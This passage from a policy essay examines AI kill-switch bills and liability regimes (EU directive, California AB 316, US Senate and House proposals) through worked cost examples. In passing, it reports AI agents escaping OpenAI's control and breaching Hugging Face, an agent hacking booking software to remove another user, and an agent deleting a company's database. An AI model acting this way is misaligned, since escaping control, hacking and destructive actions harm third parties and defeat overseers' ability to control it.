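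**Foreign users have reason to distrust the proposed power.** A German bank that relies on an American model would depend on the decisions of a US agency, and only the AI company could appeal them. The best reply is that the United States already has a cruder form of this power, as foreign users found in June, and that clear conditions for using it would be an improvement. That may not persuade the bank, which could switch to a downloadable model that no government can turn off. If many customers did the same, the kill switch would cover a smaller share of the AI in use.

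### The bill's prospects and a rival in the Senate

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. He will then be better placed to promote it, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He often cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. The result shows strong support for the first half of the bill, but it is weaker evidence of whether voters want the government to order shutdowns.

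Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would need to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The financial thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt most such software.

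Kennedy's approach removes the risk of government abuse, but it relies on executives to act against their own commercial interests. Cruise's executives refused to ground the fleet the day after one of its cars dragged a woman along the street. Neither bill had much momentum in the autumn. Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that senators of both parties expected no AI legislation to pass Congress soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

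### California's earlier attempt

California's legislature passed Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which included a shutdown duty, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill used the same $100 million threshold for computing costs as the AI Kill Switch Act, together with a minimum amount of computation. It differed mainly in when the duty began and who decided to use the switch.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
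|---|---|---|
| When the company needs a switch | Before it starts training the model | Once it sells access and meets the revenue test |
| What the switch must stop | Training, and every copy the developer controls | The model's operation and users' access |
| Who decides to use it | The developer, under conditions it has written down in advance | The developer, or the government after an incident |

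SB 1047 would have suited the Hugging Face breach better in one respect, because its shutdown duty covered models still in training or testing. It would also have required developers to describe in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down. Knight Capital had no such instructions when its software went wrong, and Lieu's bill does not clearly require them. But a written plan would not have helped OpenAI detect that its agents had escaped, and no agency could have ordered a shutdown under SB 1047 if the company had hesitated.

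SB 1047 would also have made large companies liable for harm that their technology caused, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). Lieu's bill gives victims no new right to compensation, and its penalties would go to the government. It also exempts the companies' nonpublic incident reports from freedom of information laws, so a victim would usually have to sue and request the records in court to find out what a model had done.

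## New liability rules: fault, defect or strict liability

The AI Kill Switch Act would help officials stop a model but would not help its victims get compensation. Several other laws and bills deal with compensation, and they differ mainly in what a victim must prove: that somebody was careless, that the product was defective, or only that it caused the harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate rule if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties.

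### Who bears the risk that remains

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage to strangers. The expected harm is $10 million. A $2 million precaution would halve the risk, preventing $5 million of expected harm. Eliminating the remaining risk would cost another $6 million and prevent the other $5 million of expected harm.

American courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. This test is called the Hand formula, after the judge Learned Hand. Under it, the developer is negligent if it omits the $2 million precaution, but not if it omits the $6 million one. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm the agent causes, no matter how careful the developer was.

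| Precautions taken ($ million) | Cost of precautions | Expected harm that remains | Developer's total cost under negligence | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The first | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Both | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Taking only the first precaution is cheapest for the developer under either rule, so strict liability does not make the developer more careful in this example. But it shifts the remaining $5 million of expected loss, which victims bear under negligence, to the developer.

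This can determine whether the developer releases the agent. If the agent would earn $4 million before these costs, the developer would make $2 million under negligence and release it. Under strict liability the developer would lose $3 million, so it wouldn't release the agent. That is the better result if the agent is worth only $4 million to society. But customers often value a product at more than they pay for it. If they would gain another $6 million, society would be $3 million better off with the agent, but under strict liability the developer still wouldn't release it unless it could raise its price.

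Under a defect rule, the outcome depends on the test for a defect. One of the two tests in the Key Largo case is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A $6 million change that prevents $5 million of harm is probably not reasonable, so the agent would not be defective and the victims would bear the loss, much as under negligence. The victims could win under a test based on the safety people are entitled to expect.

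### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has chosen a version of the defect test. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

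The old directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. English law still excludes most standalone software. The new directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for the resulting product. Pure information is not a product either, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a software defect or just bad information.

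| Who can be sued | When |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer, including a software developer | Whenever its product is defective |
| The maker of a defective component | If the manufacturer included the component or agreed to its inclusion |
| A company that substantially modifies a product | If it did so outside the original manufacturer's control |
| The importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
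| A company that stores and ships the product | If none of the above is in the EU |
| A distributor, and some online marketplaces | If it fails to identify one of the above within a month of being asked |

The directive does not make a deployer liable for merely using a defective product. A patient whose hospital relied on a faulty diagnostic tool could sue the tool's developer under the directive, but would need other national law to sue the hospital. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each owes the victim the full amount, and none can exclude its liability by contract.

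A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The manufacturer also remains responsible after the sale for software under its control, including for failing to supply the updates needed to keep it safe.

The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a defect. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. A negligence claim fails if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Under the directive, the parents would first present enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose and clearly explain relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

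The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury.
- The robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The third would probably help the parents here. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, if the parents face excessive difficulty in proving a defect or causation, the court must presume it once they show that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

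The second situation links the directive to the AI Act. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a court could presume a system defective if people cannot effectively oversee it and it causes an injury that oversight was meant to prevent.

The developer's best remaining defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the developer controlled the robot. It would not be enough that this developer was unaware of the defect, and a developer that knew of a 0.5% risk and decided not to pay to remove it could not use the defence. Countries can remove the defence in some circumstances, but where it applies, victims still bear the cost of undiscoverable risks.

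The directive is much narrower in the losses it covers. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, property used only for work, and data used for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own. Hugging Face and PocketOS could therefore claim nothing under it, and neither could a job applicant rejected by biased software.

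### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries had to adopt by 9 December 2026. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's product liability statute. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for losses caused by the delay.

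In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have helped the rejected applicant because it could have applied to deployers and to harms such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed in some cases that the breach caused the system's output.

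In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Some governments and companies considered the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. That argument is reasonable for injuries, but the revised directive does not cover discrimination or most claims against deployers. Victims of those harms still depend on the 27 member states' own rules about proof.

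### California bars one defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. The law would have ruled out Air Canada's apparent argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own answers.

The law still requires the claimant to prove every element of an ordinary claim, such as a duty of care, a breach, causation and a recoverable loss. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) therefore overstates the law's effect by describing it as assigning liability to the firm that deploys the agent.

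The distinction may be hard to apply. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that its agents had acted autonomously. But it could use many of the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen the agents' escape through an unknown flaw in another company's software. AB 316 therefore mainly stops companies from blaming the software itself. It does not help a victim who cannot show that any person or company was at fault.

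### Proposals in Congress that require fault

After the intrusions by AI agents, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the main American hacking law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill covers both criminal and civil liability. It describes the bill as already introduced, while a release from Hawley's office on 1 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, said the senators had "announced" it.

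The main obstacle to charging anyone is that the hacking law currently requires intent. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm points out that accounts of the Hugging Face breach would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the present law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thinks that after several such incidents companies can no longer say they did not know what their agents might do, though this is a better argument for carelessness than for intent.

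According to Mills, the bill would make a developer liable if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. This is close to a negligence standard. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing what they could do. A case against it would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The bill would also make "operators" liable, meaning those who run an agent, not employees assigned to supervise one. Accounts differ on whether the agent's or the person's recklessness would count. Mills describes liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage, while Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) says users would be liable for reckless deployment. The second version is easier to apply because courts know how to judge whether a person was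 reckless. The first would require them to decide what recklessness means for software.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who told his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed somebody else. Asking for a place in a class is not reckless, so if liability depends on the user's state of mind, he would probably not be liable, and the claim would depend on the developer's safeguards.

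### Proposals that require a defect

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to congress.wiki's *S. 2937* (2025). Bexis (2025), a blogger on product liability, lists four kinds of claim under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

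How strict the bill is therefore depends partly on which claim a victim brings. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that for a design claim, the victim would normally need to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". In some cases the court could infer a defect from the circumstances, which resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply in negligence cases.

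Developers would be the main defendants. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent. This compromise is sensible because it protects deployers without leaving victims to bear the loss when a developer goes bankrupt. Victims would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and states could keep stronger protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*.

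The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has written a model bill for states called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would make developers, distributors and deployers of powerful general-purpose models jointly liable for harm to which they contributed. When deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the model gave people a "genuine capacity" to understand, direct and countermand what it did. The court could still find a defect if a control existed but was impractical to use.

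That provision fits the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had cut-out switches but little chance to recognise when to use them. It would also make it harder for a company to rely on a reviewer who has only two minutes per applicant. Courts would consider whether the developer had tested its controls under realistic conditions, which Boeing did not do in its simulator test.

The developer would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume they would have helped the victim. A company in Tesla's position would therefore have less reason to withhold crash data. Contracts could not waive or limit claims under the bill, so a clause like Anysphere's $100 cap would not protect a developer from those claims. But the bill does not define "harm", and existing state law often excludes purely financial losses from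 product liability, so PocketOS might still have no claim.

### Proposals that require only causation

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for the harm their agents caused even if they had taken reasonable care. The person removed from the fitness class might then be able to sue the developer without examining its safeguards, though the loss would be too small to justify a lawsuit.

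The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the ARCH Act, would impose strict liability only for catastrophes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines these as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over 12 months. The bill would cover only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, not deployers or users. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

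| Proposal | Who is liable | What the claimant must prove, besides harm and causation | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers, and those who run agents | Missing reasonable safeguards, or reckless use | Announced in October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | A careless design or warning, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Introduced in September 2025 |
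| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | A defect | Model bill for states |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | No carelessness required | Discussion draft of October 2026 |
| ARCH Act | Developers of the most powerful models | That the harm was catastrophic | Model bill for states, July 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will each lapse in early January unless it passes first. The same is true of the Hawley–Murphy bill, if it has been introduced.

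### Proof and the incentive to be careful

The worked example assumed that victims always win when they should. In practice, a careless developer may escape liability because victims cannot see what happened inside the company. If the developer skips the first precaution, which costs $2 million, its expected liability is $10 million multiplied by the victims' chance of winning. Skipping the precaution therefore saves money if that chance is below one in five. The Institute makes a similar argument for the ARCH Act, saying that people outside a few companies cannot get evidence about design and safety choices.

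Another weakness of negligence is that victims must prove causation. If the developer skips the precaution and disaster follows, they must show that the precaution would probably have prevented it. But the precaution only halves the risk, so the chance that it would have prevented the disaster is exactly 50%, and the victims need to show more than 50%. Without other evidence that raises the probability, the claim fails even though the developer was clearly careless.

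Strict liability avoids both problems, but it still works only if victims win enough of their cases. The developer has to pay for some harm whether or not it takes the precaution, so skipping it would be worthwhile if victims won less than 40% of their cases. Victims should win more often, since they have less to prove, but they must still trace the harm to a particular model. This could be hard if an agent hides its activity or if the developer does not disclose a breach.

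Proof is also not always as hard as supporters of strict liability suggest. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts do not always need to look inside the software, because they can infer fault when, say, an automated car runs a red light. The EU's presumptions are based on a similar idea and ease the burden on victims without making a developer pay for every accident.

Strict liability has a clearer advantage in encouraging research. Suppose that $1 million of research would reveal a way to remove the remaining 0.5% risk for $3 million instead of $6 million. Under strict liability, the developer would spend $4 million to avoid $5 million of expected liability. Under negligence, it has no reason to do the research, because it does not pay for the remaining harm. The discovery could also cost it money, because courts would then expect it to take the cheaper precaution.

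The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that whoever can best prevent a harm should pay for it, regardless of fault. If liability depends on fault, it argues, companies invest in "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless". Knight Capital's review of its trading controls was such a process. The post would make the deployer liable, while the ARCH Act exempts deployers because they have little ability to test or fix a model. The better choice depends on the harm. PocketOS could not have retrained the model that deleted its database, but it could have kept a powerful token out of the agent's reach.

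### Effects on innovation

Critics worry that liability will discourage useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) says the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. At the Senate hearing that Roll Call covered, several Republicans said the United States must not fall behind China.

In the worked example, strict liability stopped an agent that would have benefited society by $3 million, because the developer would have paid for all of the harm but received only part of the benefit. The same could easily happen with medical research tools, whose benefits spread well beyond the people who pay for them. Courts consider these wider benefits when deciding whether an activity is dangerous enough for strict liability. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under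 current law if they consider AI socially useful.

But the same argument would excuse many risky products, since most of them benefit someone. If society wants an agent whose benefits the developer cannot charge for, it could subsidise it instead of leaving strangers to bear the losses from its accidents. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as the ARCH Act does, also leaves most ordinary products unaffected. However, the threshold is arbitrary, because victims of a $999 million property loss would still have to prove fault or a defect.

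The RISE Act would take the opposite approach by shielding developers from some claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI at work, according to congress.wiki. A patient might then be able to sue only the doctor, who could become a moral crumple zone if the software gave no sign that it was wrong.

### When the developer cannot pay

Strict liability is weakest where the possible loss exceeds the company's assets. If the developer in the example has only $300 million, it can lose no more than that, however large the disaster.

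| $ million | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without the precaution | 1% × 300 = 3 | 1% × 300 = 3 |
| Expected cost with the precaution | 2 | 2 + 0.5% × 300 = 3.5 |
| Does the developer take it? | Yes | No |

Strict liability makes this developer less careful than negligence does. Under negligence, taking the $2 million precaution removes all of the developer's liability. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves a liability that bankruptcy already limits, so the developer would spend $2 million to save $1.5 million. If the disaster happened, at least $700 million of the loss would remain unpaid under either rule.

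The largest AI companies can pay far more than $300 million, so this objection applies more to small firms and to the worst disasters. Joint liability among everyone who contributed to the model would help if one of them were rich, but it could also make large companies reluctant to supply small ones.

### Whether insurance can cover the loss

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. If the developer had to buy $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $10 million without the first precaution and $5 million with it, plus the insurer's costs and profit. The developer would take the precaution to get the lower premium. But this works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and estimate the risk accurately. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of records, but there are few records of serious accidents involving AI agents.

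One faulty model can also harm thousands of businesses on the same day, so an insurer cannot rely on most customers' premiums to pay the claims of a few. Some American insurers asked regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) argues for strict liability on the grounds that AI disasters could cause losses greater than any victim or deployer can absorb or insure. But a loss too large for insurers may also be too large for the developer, and victims would recover little from a bankrupt company. The Institute's product liability bill does not require developers to carry insurance.

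AI developers could also share the cost of compensation through a fund like the one for American nuclear accidents. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a large accident they all have to contribute to the fund, up to a legal limit. An AI fund would pay more victims than one company could and give developers a reason to monitor one another, but a cap on their payments would still leave part of the risk with the public. The revised EU directive allows member states to use compensation schemes when the liable company is insolvent, but does not require them to.

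### The American preference for lawsuits over new rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. At the White House in September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce them.

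There is a good case for relying on courts, because legislators do not have to predict which precautions will matter, and a company that knows more than any regulator can choose its own. Ohm told the Senate that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Yet the policy depends on victims winning in court, and under existing law they may not. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law will work well in some respects, but that courts may respond slowly because they can decide only the cases brought before them. Lawsuits also start after the damage, which is too late to protect people from a disaster that bankrupts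 the company.

If the administration wants liability to take the place of regulation, it has a reason to support bills that make valid claims easier to prove. Some federal proposals would do so. One draft, the Trump America AI Act, would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

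Both drafts would also override state AI laws, so their effect on victims depends on which laws they leave in place. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework that would favour companies more. It would protect developers from liability when third parties misuse their tools, and it includes a warning to Congress against open-ended liability. Under such a rule, a hospital hacked by a criminal using an AI agent might be able to sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find.
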